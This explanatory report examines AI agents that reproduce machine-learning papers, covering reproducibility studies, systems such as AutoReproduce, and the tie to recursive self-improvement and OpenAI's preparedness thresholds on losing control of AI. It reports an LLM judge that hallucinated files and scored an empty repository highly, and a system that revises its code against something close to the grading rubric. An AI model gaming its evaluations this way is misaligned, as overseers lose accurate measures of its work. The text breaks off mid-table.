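# Automating the Reproduction of AI Research Papers: What It Could Speed Up and Where It Stops

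## What does it mean to reproduce a machine-learning paper?

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which programs learn a task from data. Most papers in the field report experiments. Researchers propose a method, train a model with it, test the model on data it has not seen, and compare its score with those of older methods in a table. Reproducing such a paper means obtaining results consistent with the ones it reports, using any approach faithful to the original. Researchers do this before they build on a method, and sometimes because they doubt it.

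Until a few years ago, only people could reproduce a machine-learning paper. AI systems can now sometimes read a paper, get or write the code, run the experiment and compare the results with the published table. How much this could speed up AI research depends on what reproduction involves and which parts of it the systems now do.

### One experiment from start to finish

*iTransformer* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model that forecasts many related time series at once. One of the paper's tests uses Traffic, a dataset of hourly readings taken in 2015 and 2016 by 862 sensors on freeways around San Francisco Bay. Each reading is an occupancy rate, a measure of how full the road was. The model takes 96 hours of readings and predicts the next 96, and the paper reports a mean squared error of 0.395. Suppose someone wants to arrive at that number independently.

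The person first has to find the version of the Traffic dataset that Liu and colleagues took from an earlier forecasting paper. The next step is data preprocessing, which is everything done to raw data before it goes into a model. The person splits the record in chronological order, because a random split would leak future data into the training part. The first 12,185 time points are for training, the next 1,757 are for validation, which is used to choose settings, and the last 3,509 are for testing.

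The readings also need scaling, a step that is easy to miss. Liu and colleagues refer to the data-processing procedure of TimesNet, an earlier model. *Learning What to Share* (Khoury, Omari and Schuster, 2026), which uses the same dataset, explicitly standardizes each sensor's readings using the training period alone and measures errors in the standardized units. An occupancy rate lies between 0 and 1, so a mean squared error of 0.395 on the raw readings would put the typical forecast off by about 0.63, which is implausibly large. Someone who skipped the scaling would get a far smaller error and might wrongly believe they had beaten the paper's result.

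Next the person builds the model. A Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, works on a set of tokens. Most earlier Transformer forecasters made one token out of everything the sensors recorded in one hour. iTransformer (the "i" is for "inverted") instead turns each sensor's whole 96-hour history into one token, a vector of 256 or 512 numbers. An attention layer mixes information across the 862 tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. After two to four such blocks, a final layer converts each token into 96 predicted values.

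Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the squared error on the training part of the data. The paper's appendix specifies ten passes through the data, batches of 32, and the Adam optimizer. For other settings it lists options, with three values for the learning rate, three for the number of blocks, and two for the token size, which makes 18 combinations. Liu and colleagues warn that the learning rate needs careful selection on datasets with as many series as Traffic, so a person working from the appendix has to do some searching among these combinations.

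What remains is arithmetic. The trained model forecasts each stretch of the test period, and the error is

MSE = (1/n) Σ (predicted − actual)²

where n counts every sensor and every hour in every test window, well over 200 million predictions in all. The person then puts the result beside 0.395 and decides whether it is close enough.

### Rerunning and reimplementing

A shorter way is to run the code that Liu and colleagues put online. A paper's artifacts are the code, the data, and sometimes the trained model weights that its authors release with it. Running the released code is called a rerun, while writing new code from the paper, as in the walk-through above, is called a reimplementation.

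Researchers use "replicability" and "reproducibility" inconsistently. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient, machine-learning researcher Edward Raff follows an older usage in which "replicability" means running the authors' code and "reproducibility" means getting the result without it. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues call *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* a replication study in the title and a reproducibility study in most of the text, and it contains both kinds of attempt. Other fields have their own conventions. "Reproduction" can serve as the general word if the writer also says whether the authors' code was used.

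Rerunning the released code and reimplementing the method from the paper test different things. A successful rerun shows that the code produces the published number. If a bug inflates that number, the rerun will inflate it too, and Gundersen and colleagues warn that the code may not even implement the method the article describes. A successful reimplementation is evidence that the paper describes the method well enough to reproduce it. Raff refused to look at authors' code on the grounds that if nobody can get the result without it, the paper may have failed to capture what made the method work.

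The rerun of iTransformer was about as successful as reruns get. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran the released code 100 times on the 96-hour Traffic task. Their mean absolute error, the average size of the forecast errors, averaged 0.2686 across runs, compared with the 0.268 that Liu and colleagues had reported. Even so, they had to modify the code to control its randomness and save the outcomes. They also did not finish iTransformer's two longest Traffic forecasts, because the runs exceeded the memory of their A100 graphics cards, a newer model than the single 16-gigabyte P100 that Liu and colleagues list.

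### Why two honest runs give different numbers

Those 100 runs did not all end at 0.2686. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. Both depend on a seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. With a different seed, the same code on the same machine produces a slightly different model.

The difference between runs varies widely from model to model. Across its 100 seeds, iTransformer's error on this task differed by 0.0025 between the best and worst runs. Autoformer, an older forecaster, had a gap of 0.0724 on the same data, nearly thirty times as large. Coakley and Gundersen found a spread of 3.2 percentage points in the accuracy of ResNet56, a common image classifier, on a small standard image set. Such spreads can reverse a ranking. Coakley and Gundersen recount a case in which two systems for recognizing names in text had published scores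 of 90.94 and 91.21, but the lower-scoring system came out ahead when researchers ran both with many seeds.

A researcher can fix the random seed, but hardware and software are harder to hold constant. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can change from one card or software library to the next. Because the processor rounds as it adds, a different order gives a slightly different sum, and training can magnify the difference. Coakley and Gundersen review a study in which Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight by the smallest amount the machine could represent and got substantially different performance. In another study in their review, Pham and colleagues traced differences of up to 2.9% in overall accuracy to hardware and software alone.

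Anyone who checks a reproduction therefore needs a tolerance, and the right one depends on the model. On the Traffic task, a tolerance of 0.01 would be four times the entire spread of iTransformer's runs, which is loose enough to hide a real mistake, yet it would exclude many good Autoformer runs. Coakley and Gundersen conclude that people should try to reproduce the distribution of results over many runs instead of one number. This is sound advice, but it multiplies the computation each experiment needs.

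Suppose someone reimplements iTransformer from scratch and gets a mean squared error of 0.41 on the 96-hour Traffic task. That is only about 4% above the published 0.395, but Liu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.001 over five seeds, so a different setting or a mistake in the code would be a better explanation for the gap than luck with the seeds.

This person's error of 0.41 does not match the reported 0.395, but it would support the paper's main claim about as well. Liu and colleagues were arguing that inverting the tokens helps, and in their tests the ordinary Transformer had an error of 0.647 on this task. The mismatch would matter more for a claim that rests on a thin margin, such as the paper's finding that removing the feed-forward network raises the error to 0.427. Gundersen and colleagues make a similar distinction when they grade reproductions. They count an experiment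 as identical if the outcome matches exactly, as consistent if the outcome differs but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion, and otherwise as failed.

### How often people succeed

Raff spent eight years writing machine-learning algorithms from scratch for his own software library, and he kept notes. From these notes he compiled a list of 255 papers that he had tried to implement without looking at the authors' code. He had succeeded with 162, or 63.5%.

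Raff rightly treats this figure with caution. He made all 255 attempts himself, so the results depend on his particular skills. He reports that he failed with every Bayesian and every fairness paper he tried, and he blames himself rather than those fields. He therefore considers his rate a lower bound. Gundersen and colleagues suspect that it is too high, because Raff chose papers relevant to his library, most of them on statistical methods, and each one he implemented made the next easier.

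For 50 papers, Raff emailed the authors to ask how to reproduce their work. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. Authors who reply may also write more careful papers, so the replies may not explain the whole difference. Still, a difference this large suggests that papers leave out much of what a reproducer needs. *AutoReproduce* (Zhao, Sang et al., 2026), a paper on automating reproduction, attributes such gaps to tacit knowledge, the implementation habits that specialists in a field share and see no need to write down. The result is an unstated detail, a choice that affects the outcome but is missing from the text.

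Gundersen and colleagues took a different sample, 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They excluded eight because they could not get the data or hardware, and spent at most 40 hours on each of the other 22. They did not contact the authors, since they believed the documentation should be enough. They used the original code when it had been released along with the data, and wrote their own when only the data was available.

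| What the authors released | Papers tried | All completed experiments agreed | Some agreed | None agreed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Counting partial successes, the success rate is 86% with code and 33% without. The gap is large, but the first figure is based on seven papers, so one different result would change it by 14 points. A paper could also count as "completed" with some experiments left undone. The team got through every experiment in only three of the 22 papers, and one of the full successes is based on a single experiment out of ten.

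Other attempts to run published code have succeeded much less often. Gundersen and colleagues cite three, with success rates of 25%, 26% and 32%. One covered eight papers about language processing, and another covered computer systems research outside AI. Famous papers probably have better code than most.

Raff found that released code was at best a weak sign that a paper would reproduce. He never opened the code, so its release could predict his success only if authors who share code also write clearer papers, and apparently they mostly don't. But people who did open the code found it a great help, even when it was badly documented or incomplete. More than half of the 22 papers described their implementation ambiguously, and code settles many such ambiguities.

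People still reproduce papers by hand, and the field has begun to recognize this work formally. The annual Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) is for the first time an official track of NeurIPS, a main machine-learning conference. It accepted 16 papers this year, including two pairs in which both papers re-examine the same original work.

### An experiment, a repository, a research project

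This leaves open how much of a paper someone has to redo. Gundersen and colleagues define an experiment as one method run on one dataset, so running iTransformer on Traffic is one experiment. The main comparison in the iTransformer paper runs 11 models on 13 public datasets, which makes 143 experiments, each at four forecast lengths. The paper also includes ablations, which are tests that remove or swap parts of a model to see what each contributes.

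The code for all this is a repository of many interdependent files, including the competing methods, the ablations and the configuration for every run. Rebuilding a whole repository takes more work than rebuilding one experiment, and the files also have to keep working together, since a change made for one dataset can break the runs on another.

The research project is even larger. Somebody had to suspect that forecasting models were arranging their tokens the wrong way round, choose tests that would show it, and decide when the evidence was good enough to publish. Little of that work is visible in the code, and a person at that stage has no published result of 0.395 to aim for.

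The systems that now attempt reproduction are agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly runs a command, reads the output and decides what to do next. Its scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure to follow. AutoReproduce, Zhao and colleagues' system, is one such scaffold. One of its 13 test tasks is iTransformer on Traffic, which comes with the preprocessing code already written. Zhao and colleagues state that their method handles individual experiments and not repositories, which places it at the experiment level, the narrowest of the three scopes of automation.

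## Why would automatic reproduction speed up AI research?

AutoReproduce handles one experiment at a time, but Zhao and colleagues expect that automating reproduction will significantly advance automation across AI. They call efficient reproduction "pivotal to accelerating scientific progress". Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI give a similar motive for *PaperBench* (2025), a test in which agents reproduce published machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. They write that agents that can do this on their own "could accelerate machine learning progress". They find the prospect exciting but want it studied carefully so that AI capabilities develop safely.

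Automatic reproduction could speed up AI research in several ways. Each depends on a different assumption about how research works, and some of these assumptions are much more likely to be true than others.

### Saving skilled labour

Reproducing a paper takes expertise and a lot of time. Starace and colleagues estimate that each paper in their test would take an expert at least several days, and Zhao and colleagues describe "prohibitive costs in time and expertise". An agent that did the job overnight would save the researcher those days.

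How much automatic reproduction speeds up a whole field depends on how much of the field's time goes into reproduction. In Normal Tech's *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that experts spend "millions of hours every year" on reproducing computational results, but they gave no source for the figure. A million hours is about 500 people working full time for a year. Even five million hours would be 2,500 people, spread over every science that relies on computation. Saving all of that work would be welcome but would barely change the pace of research.

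The hours people now spend reproducing papers are probably a poor guide to how much automation would help, because most possible reproductions are never attempted. Gundersen and colleagues gave up on a paper after 40 hours, and Raff's 255 attempts took eight years. If reproduction took little effort, researchers would do far more of it, and the main benefit would come from what they did with the results.

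### Baselines to build on

Researchers can use a reproduced method as a baseline, an older method they run beside their own to show that theirs is better. The main comparison in the iTransformer paper uses ten baselines. Anyone proposing a new forecasting model has to get a similar set of other people's methods working, and Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues suggest in the Normal Tech essay that agents could do this work. Others could then test and extend a method soon after its paper came out, whether or not its authors had released usable code.

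Automatic reproduction only helps if the agent's version is faithful. Slightly broken baselines could slow progress while making it look faster. Suppose an agent rebuilds iTransformer with a small mistake and gets an error of 0.45 on the Traffic task. A new model with an error of 0.42 would appear to beat it, although Liu and colleagues had already reported 0.395. A careful reader would notice this on Traffic, but researchers most need to run baselines themselves on new datasets, where there is no published number to compare with.

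An agent shortens only the human part of the work. Training runs take as long as before, so the gain is largest for methods that are fiddly to implement but quick to train.

### Catching results that are wrong

Researchers lose time when they build on unreliable results. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues point out that reviewers could use automatic reproduction to look for flaws, and journals and conferences could use it to check papers before or after publication. They cite the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which experts failed to reproduce over a third of the papers even with the code and data. Zhao and colleagues likewise say they aim to automate scientific verification.

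Using automatic reproduction to filter out wrong papers is harder, because a reproduction may fail through the agent's fault rather than the paper's. If ten of 100 papers are wrong, an agent that never reproduces a wrong result but reproduces only 60% of the sound ones will fail on 46 papers, 36 of which are sound. If it reproduces 90% of the sound papers, it will fail on 19, of which nine are sound. Nearly half of the flagged papers would still be sound, and a person would have to look into each one. A filter therefore needs a much more reliable agent than a tool for making baselines does, since a researcher who fails to get one baseline can pick another.

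Successes are easier to interpret, although a successful rerun may only have repeated a bug in the released code.

### The case for a narrow tool

Saving labour, supplying baselines and catching errors would all be useful even if AI never did any research of its own. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues would claim little beyond these benefits. They built CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce a paper's findings when the code and data are available, and they present it as a way to make AI useful for "well-scoped tasks". They wrote that visions of AI automating science "are enticing, but aren't within reach, and lead to ...".

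Their example was the AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers about them. It didn't check whether its ideas were new, and Sakana had not asked any humans to review the papers. Rerunning a paper's code is a much narrower task, and people can verify the result.

They also doubt that such a tool needs general intelligence to be valuable. They spent a few days adapting a general-purpose agent to reproduction, and its accuracy on the hardest tasks more than doubled. If agents can be adapted to other tasks as easily, AI could save a great deal of scientific labour even if no single system can do everything unaided.

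Automated science is no longer out of reach in the sense they meant in 2024. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) lists agents that run the whole research process, from generating an idea to writing the paper. The worry about flawed science has held up better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that automated researchers produce fluent papers "whose claims resist auditing". It also finds that models training on their own output improve where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and get worse where they can't. Reproduction has an advantage here because the agent can check its work against a published result.

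### Most of the steps of an experiment

Reproduction also resembles original research closely enough that some researchers use it to measure how well AI agents can do research. To replicate a paper in full, as Starace and colleagues define the task, an agent has to understand the paper's contributions, write all the code from scratch, and run the experiments, monitoring them and fixing problems. A researcher testing a new idea does nearly all of this too. But a reproduction is easier to grade because it can be compared with a finished paper, whereas a new idea has no known answer.

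Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues accept a modest version of this claim. They describe CORE-Bench as the first step in a larger project to measure how well AI automates increasingly difficult research tasks.

An agent reproducing a paper starts with both the idea and the tests that would show its value, so a high score is weaker evidence about original research than it looks. How far the skill carries over has to be tested separately. Low scores are also ambiguous. An agent may miss the published number because the paper omits the learning rate, a problem that nobody has when running their own experiment.

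### When AI improves AI

If AI automates part of AI research, the result may be a better AI, which can then do more of the next round of research, whereas automating part of chemistry just produces more chemistry. This feedback argument is why a tool for reproducing machine-learning papers attracts more attention than one for economics papers.

Agents already write training code, speed up the programs that run on graphics processors and help design other agents. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, this work makes models cheaper to train and run but doesn't make the research process itself more efficient. Problems tend to get harder as a field advances, so further progress takes ever more human effort. Recursive self-improvement means using agents to improve the research process, so that each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

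*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three claims: AI can assist AI research, better AI can strengthen that assistance, and the process can become autonomous enough to sustain itself. Plenty of evidence supports the first claim. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, according to the company, its agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do. But days of work measure effort, and saving effort at one stage may not shorten the whole development cycle. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, it "remains unclear" whether self-improving agents make frontier research more efficient.

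### What a growth model adds

Economists have worked out in more detail when such a loop would speed up and when it would die out. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI could raise world economic growth to 30% a year, about ten times the normal rate in rich countries today. Their paper is about the economy as a whole, but Zhao and colleagues cite it when they introduce automatic reproduction.

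The argument begins with a peculiarity of labour. A society can invest its output in more machines, but it cannot invest it in more workers, because the population grows at its own pace. AI that could replace human workers would remove this limit, since money buys chips and chips run AI. In the simplest version of the model, output is

Y = A · K^β

where K is capital, which now includes the AI workers, and A is productivity, the amount the economy gets out of its inputs. If β is 1, doubling the capital doubles the output. Research raises productivity, but new ideas get harder to find as it rises:

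growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) · I^λ

Here, I is research investment, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and φ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth keeps accelerating if λ/φ + β is greater than 1.

One estimate of λ/φ for the US economy is 0.32. If β is 1, ten times the inputs would then eventually give 10^1.32, or about 21 times the output. Investing that output increases inputs by even more, and so on. Growth keeps accelerating as long as β stays above 0.68. Below that, ideas get harder to find faster than the extra investment can make up for.

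The same reasoning could apply to a laboratory staffed by AI agents, but with different numbers. The 0.32 figure is for productivity across the US economy, and returns to research on language models could be much better or much worse.

More relevant to reproduction is what Erdil and Besiroglu say about partial automation. Let f be the share of tasks that AI cannot do, and let ρ be a negative number that is further below zero the more a shortage in one task holds up the others. If AI does the remaining tasks in practically unlimited quantity, output rises by a factor of

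f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

With ρ at −1, which is within the range they consider plausible, automating 90% of tasks raises output a hundredfold. If reproduction makes up 10% of the work in AI research and agents take over all of it, the same formula gives an increase by a factor of 1.23. The 10% is illustrative, and so is the value of ρ, which comes from studies of capital and labour in the US economy. Still, the formula shows why automating one kind of task can matter so little by itself. The tasks that aren't automated hold up the rest, so most of the gain comes when the last few are automated.

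The hundredfold figure also assumes that computing power won't be a constraint. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's hardware could run at most perhaps 100 million simulated workers. They note that if AI adds only nine times the existing input on each task, even complete automation raises output no more than tenfold.

They consider nine objections and judge each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. If AI can do nearly all human work, they still put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, because several small chances of failure add up and the models describe conditions that no economy has experienced.

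Some of the objections also apply to AI research. Certain tasks may need vastly more computation or data to automate than others, so automation could take decades. A ten-thousandfold rise in output would not count as explosive if it took 80 years. Unreliable AI could also force companies to keep people in charge of important decisions. If a quarter of tasks stayed with humans and the tasks depended tightly on one another, output would rise only about eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu find it quite plausible that this would block explosive growth.

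*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply from the US think tank FAI, called the analysis useful as a thought experiment but limited in its methods. That seems fair, at least for this report's purpose. The model describes what follows once AI can do nearly everything, and it gives no reason to think that reproducing experiments leads to AI that capable.

### A warning sign for AI companies

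The companies building these systems treat the feedback loop as both a goal and a danger. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed building "an automated AI researcher" among the company's main goals, along with finding ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. OpenAI also has a policy that could require it to stop development because of this same capability.

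That policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement:

| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI has committed to |
|---|---|---|
| High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Strong security controls |
| Critical | Fully automate AI research, shown either by a superhuman research-scientist agent or by a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

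OpenAI reasons that new capabilities and risks could begin to appear so fast that people can't oversee them and might lose control of the AI itself. If progress took a fifth of the time it took in 2024, a step like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks.

Neither threshold mentions reproducing papers. Starace and colleagues had proposed PaperBench as a measure of "model autonomy", a category in the 2023 version of the framework. Thirteen days after OpenAI released PaperBench, the new version split up that category and gave self-improvement its own thresholds. Those thresholds concern a model's effect on OpenAI's research as a whole, so a reproduction score can be an early sign that a model is approaching a threshold, but it cannot establish that the model has reached it.

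Starace and colleagues also proposed their test as a measure of autonomous capabilities for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and of machine-learning research ability for Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, both in their 2024 versions. The policies differ in detail, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists among the shared elements a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before safeguards are in place.

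OpenAI's thresholds may change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after a security incident and early evidence of dangerous hacking ability in an upcoming model, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. The current thresholds also leave a lot of room for judgment, since the High threshold compares a model's effect with that of an imagined human assistant.

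The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI makes this judgment about itself. The safety report for its GPT-5.5 model included outside evaluations of biological and cybersecurity risks, but none of self-improvement. The essay also criticizes the framework for not defining a "superhuman" research agent. Reproduction tests could provide a little of the missing outside evidence. Starace and colleagues released the code for PaperBench, so independent groups can run it on any model they can access, though a company's most capable models may be unreleased.

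## How does a system turn a paper into a running experiment?

AutoReproduce starts with a paper, a short instruction and code that prepares the data for the model. For iTransformer, the instruction specifies the Traffic dataset, the folder that holds the data, and mean squared error as the metric to report. The system then has to reimplement the paper by working out the method, writing its own model and training script, and getting them to run.

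Two agents share the work. The research agent reads papers and compares code with them, while the code agent writes, runs and repairs the code. Both use the same language model with different prompts.

### Reading the paper and the papers behind it

Extracting text from a PDF often garbles formulas and tables, so AutoReproduce first converts the paper with MinerU, an open-source tool that preserves them better. The research agent then writes separate summaries of the whole paper, the method and its formulas, and the experimental settings.

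A summary of a paper cannot include details the paper left out. To find those details, Zhao and colleagues have the agents look through the paper's references, a procedure they call paper lineage. A new method usually grows out of a few older ones, whose code shows how people in that field normally do things.

The research agent picks the three references closest to the paper in subject and method. It favours the baselines in the main experiment and is prompted to skip commonly cited works, such as the paper that introduced the Transformer. It downloads the three papers, summarizes them and looks for links to their code. The code agent then searches each repository and keeps only the files that could help with the task. It uses these files and the summaries as worked examples when it writes its own code. If a cited paper has no public code, the agents use only its summary.

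iTransformer shows why this could work. TimesNet, the source of its data-processing procedure, is also one of its baselines, so an agent that follows the citations has a good chance of finding the procedure.

To test the selection, Zhao and colleagues had experts list the five most relevant references for each of 13 papers. The agent's three picks included the experts' first choice 77% of the time, and on average 2.2 of the three were on the experts' list. So the agent mostly finds the right papers, but if those papers share a mistake, the reproduction may well copy it.

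### Writing code that runs

The code agent first loads a small sample of the data and prints its size and type. A batch from the Traffic dataset might hold 32 stretches of 96 hours for 862 sensors, and the model has to accept an array of exactly that shape. This check matters because most of the errors Zhao and colleagues reviewed by hand came from arrays of the wrong shape inside the model.

Next the coding agent writes the model and runs it on a sample batch. If the code crashes, the agent first analyses the error message, then replaces only the faulty lines. Separating these steps made debugging noticeably more successful. The research agent also compares the code with its summary of the method and points out mismatches. Sometimes it finds that the summary was incomplete and updates it. The two agents repeat this process until the research agent approves the code.

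The same loop then produces the full experiment, including training and testing. To test the code quickly, the code agent adds early exits that stop each stage after a moment. A shape error will usually crash the program on the first batch, so finding it doesn't require hours of training. When everything works, the agent removes the exits and tidies the code for the real run.

These quick tests can't show that the model learns properly. Code with a learning rate ten times too high would usually pass them, and only the research agent might catch the error, by reading the code. The workflow also has no step in which the agents compare the trained model's score with the published one and try again, as a person probably would.

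The agents get up to 20 attempts to repair each stage, but most bugs they can fix are gone after five to eight. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the underlying model, each experiment cost $1.87 on average.

### Thirteen papers with known answers

Zhao and colleagues tested the system on ReproduceBench, a benchmark they built from 13 papers in different areas of AI, including image dehazing, human motion prediction and product recommendation. For each area, they looked at five to ten candidate papers and kept at most one whose code was complete and gave reproducible results. They then trimmed the official code to the one experiment they wanted, ran it, and used their result as the reference. For iTransformer, the reference was 0.4008, slightly worse than the published 0.395.

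Because of this selection, a failure is probably the agent's fault and not the paper's, but the benchmark is also easier than a random sample of papers would be.

The 13 papers use different measures, so the benchmark converts each result into a relative gap:

gap = |P_ref − P_agent| / max(P_ref, P_agent)

The gap is the difference between the reference result (P_ref) and the agent's result (P_agent), divided by the larger of the two so that it can't exceed 1. If the reference error is 0.1 and the agent's model has an error of 0.3, the gap is 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. If the code doesn't run, P_agent counts as 0 and the gap is 1.

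The formula ignores the direction of the difference, so beating the reference also counts as a gap. An agent that reduced the error on Traffic to 0.30 would have a gap of 25%, the same as one with an error of about 0.54. This makes sense for reproduction, where an unexpectedly good result can indicate a mistake such as test data leaking into training.

A bigger weakness is that the gap depends on the scale of each measure. Doubling the mean squared error on Traffic gives a gap of 50%. The dehazing paper measures image quality on a logarithmic scale, where doubling the squared error lowers a reference score of 39.68 by about 3 points, a gap of only 8%. Averaging gaps across such different scales therefore gives a rough guide at best.

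### Crashes and wrong numbers

The main competing system in the test was PaperCoder, from *Paper2Code* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025). It was designed to write a whole repository from a paper without running the code along the way. Zhao and colleagues also tried Agent Laboratory, a more general research assistant. Each system attempted every paper three times, for 39 runs.

| System | Underlying model | Runs that executed | Average gap, all runs | Average gap, executed runs only |
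|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | GPT-4o | 23.08% | 82.31% | about 23% |
| PaperCoder | o3-mini | 17.94% | 89.23% | about 40% |
| AutoReproduce | GPT-4o | 76.92% | 41.77% | about 24% |
| AutoReproduce | o3-mini | 92.31% | 24.31% | about 18% |
| AutoReproduce | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.87% | 19.72% | about 15% |

AutoReproduce's best result was a 19.72% gap with 94.87% of runs executed, compared with an 89.23% gap and 17.94% of runs executed for PaperCoder. These results used different models, but the difference is nearly as large when both systems use o3-mini.

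The last column follows from the other two. Every crash adds a gap of 1, so if r is the share of runs that executed,

gap among executed runs = (average gap − (1 − r)) / r

For AutoReproduce with Gemini 2.5 Pro, this is (0.1972 − 0.0513)/0.9487, or about 0.15. For PaperCoder it is about 0.40, although that figure comes from only seven runs.

Most of AutoReproduce's lead comes from getting the code to run, which doesn't guarantee correct results. With GPT-4o, its executed runs were no closer to the reference than Agent Laboratory's. That comparison is a little unfair to AutoReproduce, since Agent Laboratory completed only nine runs, probably on the easier papers.

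A gap of 15% is also far larger than differences between random seeds would explain for a model as stable as iTransformer. On the Traffic dataset, it would mean an error of about 0.47. That would still support the paper's main claim, but iTransformer has a lower error, 0.427, even without its feed-forward network, so nobody could use such a reproduction to study what the components do.

Zhao and colleagues first released the system in May 2025, and all the models in the table are well behind those of late 2026, so the exact scores are out of date. The comparisons between versions of the system are more likely to still be valid.

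### What each step contributes

Zhao and colleagues ran AutoReproduce with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, removing one part of the system at a time. They measured the gap and had a language model score the code out of 100.

| Version | Judge's score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69.97 | 31.62% |
| No refinement by the research agent | 65.78 | 36.37% |
| No paper lineage | 63.15 | 39.59% |
| No MinerU | 58.42 | 47.81% |
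| No debugging or refinement | 68.32 | 88.78% |

Debugging matters most by a wide margin. Without debugging and the research agent's refinement, AutoReproduce does about as badly as PaperCoder. Converting the PDF properly comes second, ahead of the system's more sophisticated parts, because an agent that misreads the formulas can't implement them.

The benefit of paper lineage is less certain. Removing it raised the average gap by 8 points, but each reduced version ran only once on each of the 13 papers, so a single extra crash could account for up to 7.7 of those points. Lineage probably helps somewhat, because it improved the score from 44.1% to 48.5% on a larger test that grades code for 20 papers.

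### Why reading the code is not enough

Without debugging or refinement, the judge's score fell only slightly, from 69.97 to 68.32, while the gap nearly tripled, since code that looks right to a language model can still crash.

How misleading this is depends on what the judge is given. In the simplest setup, Zhao and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model extract five key points from the paper and check the generated code against them. PaperCoder scored 90.41 on this test and AutoReproduce 90.86, both with o3-mini, although only 7 of PaperCoder's 39 runs had executed, compared with 36 of AutoReproduce's.

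A paper describes its method in general terms. Suppose it calls for a convolutional encoder, a network that scans an image with small filters. Almost any such encoder fits that description, so the judge gives high marks even to one with the wrong filter spacing or padding. Human graders found that the agents got the overall architecture right but often missed these details. The agents also struggled with the schedule for lowering the learning rate, which many papers don't give.

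Comparing the generated code only with the authors' code has the opposite problem, because it penalizes the agent for not matching choices that the paper never mentioned. Giving the judge both the key points and the authors' code worked best. Its scores then correlated at about 0.8 with those of five student graders, compared with 0.37 to 0.52 when it saw only the paper. The students used criteria similar to the judge's, which may explain some of the agreement.

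Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HiRAS*, examined the benchmark that came with PaperCoder, in which a judge can score a repository from 1 to 5 without seeing the authors' code. An empty repository got 3.89, and one with only documentation and settings files got 4.67, almost as much as the authors' real code at 4.75. The judge had apparently hallucinated files. Giving the judge the number and layout of the repository's files, along with clearer instructions, lowered the empty repository's score to 1.

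### Other ways to organize the work

Most of PaperCoder's work is planning. It lists the files the repository needs, sets out how they fit together and in what order to write them, and collects the experiment's settings in one place. It then analyses what each file must do and writes the files one by one, using the earlier ones as context.

When PaperCoder's code crashes, the repair is often small. Seo and colleagues report that it took changes to 0.81% of the lines on average. This can be consistent with PaperCoder's poor results in the AutoReproduce test, because one bad line is enough to stop a program, and 0.81% of a 1,000-line program is about eight lines.

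Later systems add more checking. *RePro* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to turn the paper into a checklist, with an average of 164 items that the code either passes or fails. After a first draft, one agent checks every item, another plans the corrections and a third makes them. Four rounds raised the score from 52.8% to 62.6% on PaperBench Code-Dev, a version of OpenAI's PaperBench that grades the code without running it. A fifth round lowered the score slightly. The checklist comes from the paper alone, yet it covers 79% of the items in the experts' grading rubric. This suggests the checklist is good, but it also means that RePro revises its code against something close to that rubric.

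In a fixed sequence of steps, an early mistake carries into later steps because the system never goes back to correct it. In HiRAS, Hong and colleagues address this by adding manager agents that inspect the work and can send any specialist agent back to redo it. For example, if the agent that runs the code reports a crash, the manager calls the coding agent again with the details.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) designed *ReproAgent* to keep requirements from getting lost during a long job. The system records each requirement in the paper being reproduced, along with the passage it comes from and the file that has to implement it. It also attaches relevant code from related repositories, much as paper lineage does. A later check looks for every requirement, so the agents can't drop one unnoticed.

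ReproAgent provides better evidence than the AutoReproduce ablation that related code is useful. With Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model, removing the code from related repositories cut the average score from 39.7 to 21.6, and the score fell on all 20 papers. For one paper that described the general task but not how to organize the files and save the results, the score dropped from 50.6 to 13.9.

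These systems report scores with different underlying models, so their best numbers can't be compared directly. The fairest comparisons keep the model the same:

| Underlying model | Simpler systems | More elaborate system |
|---|---|---|
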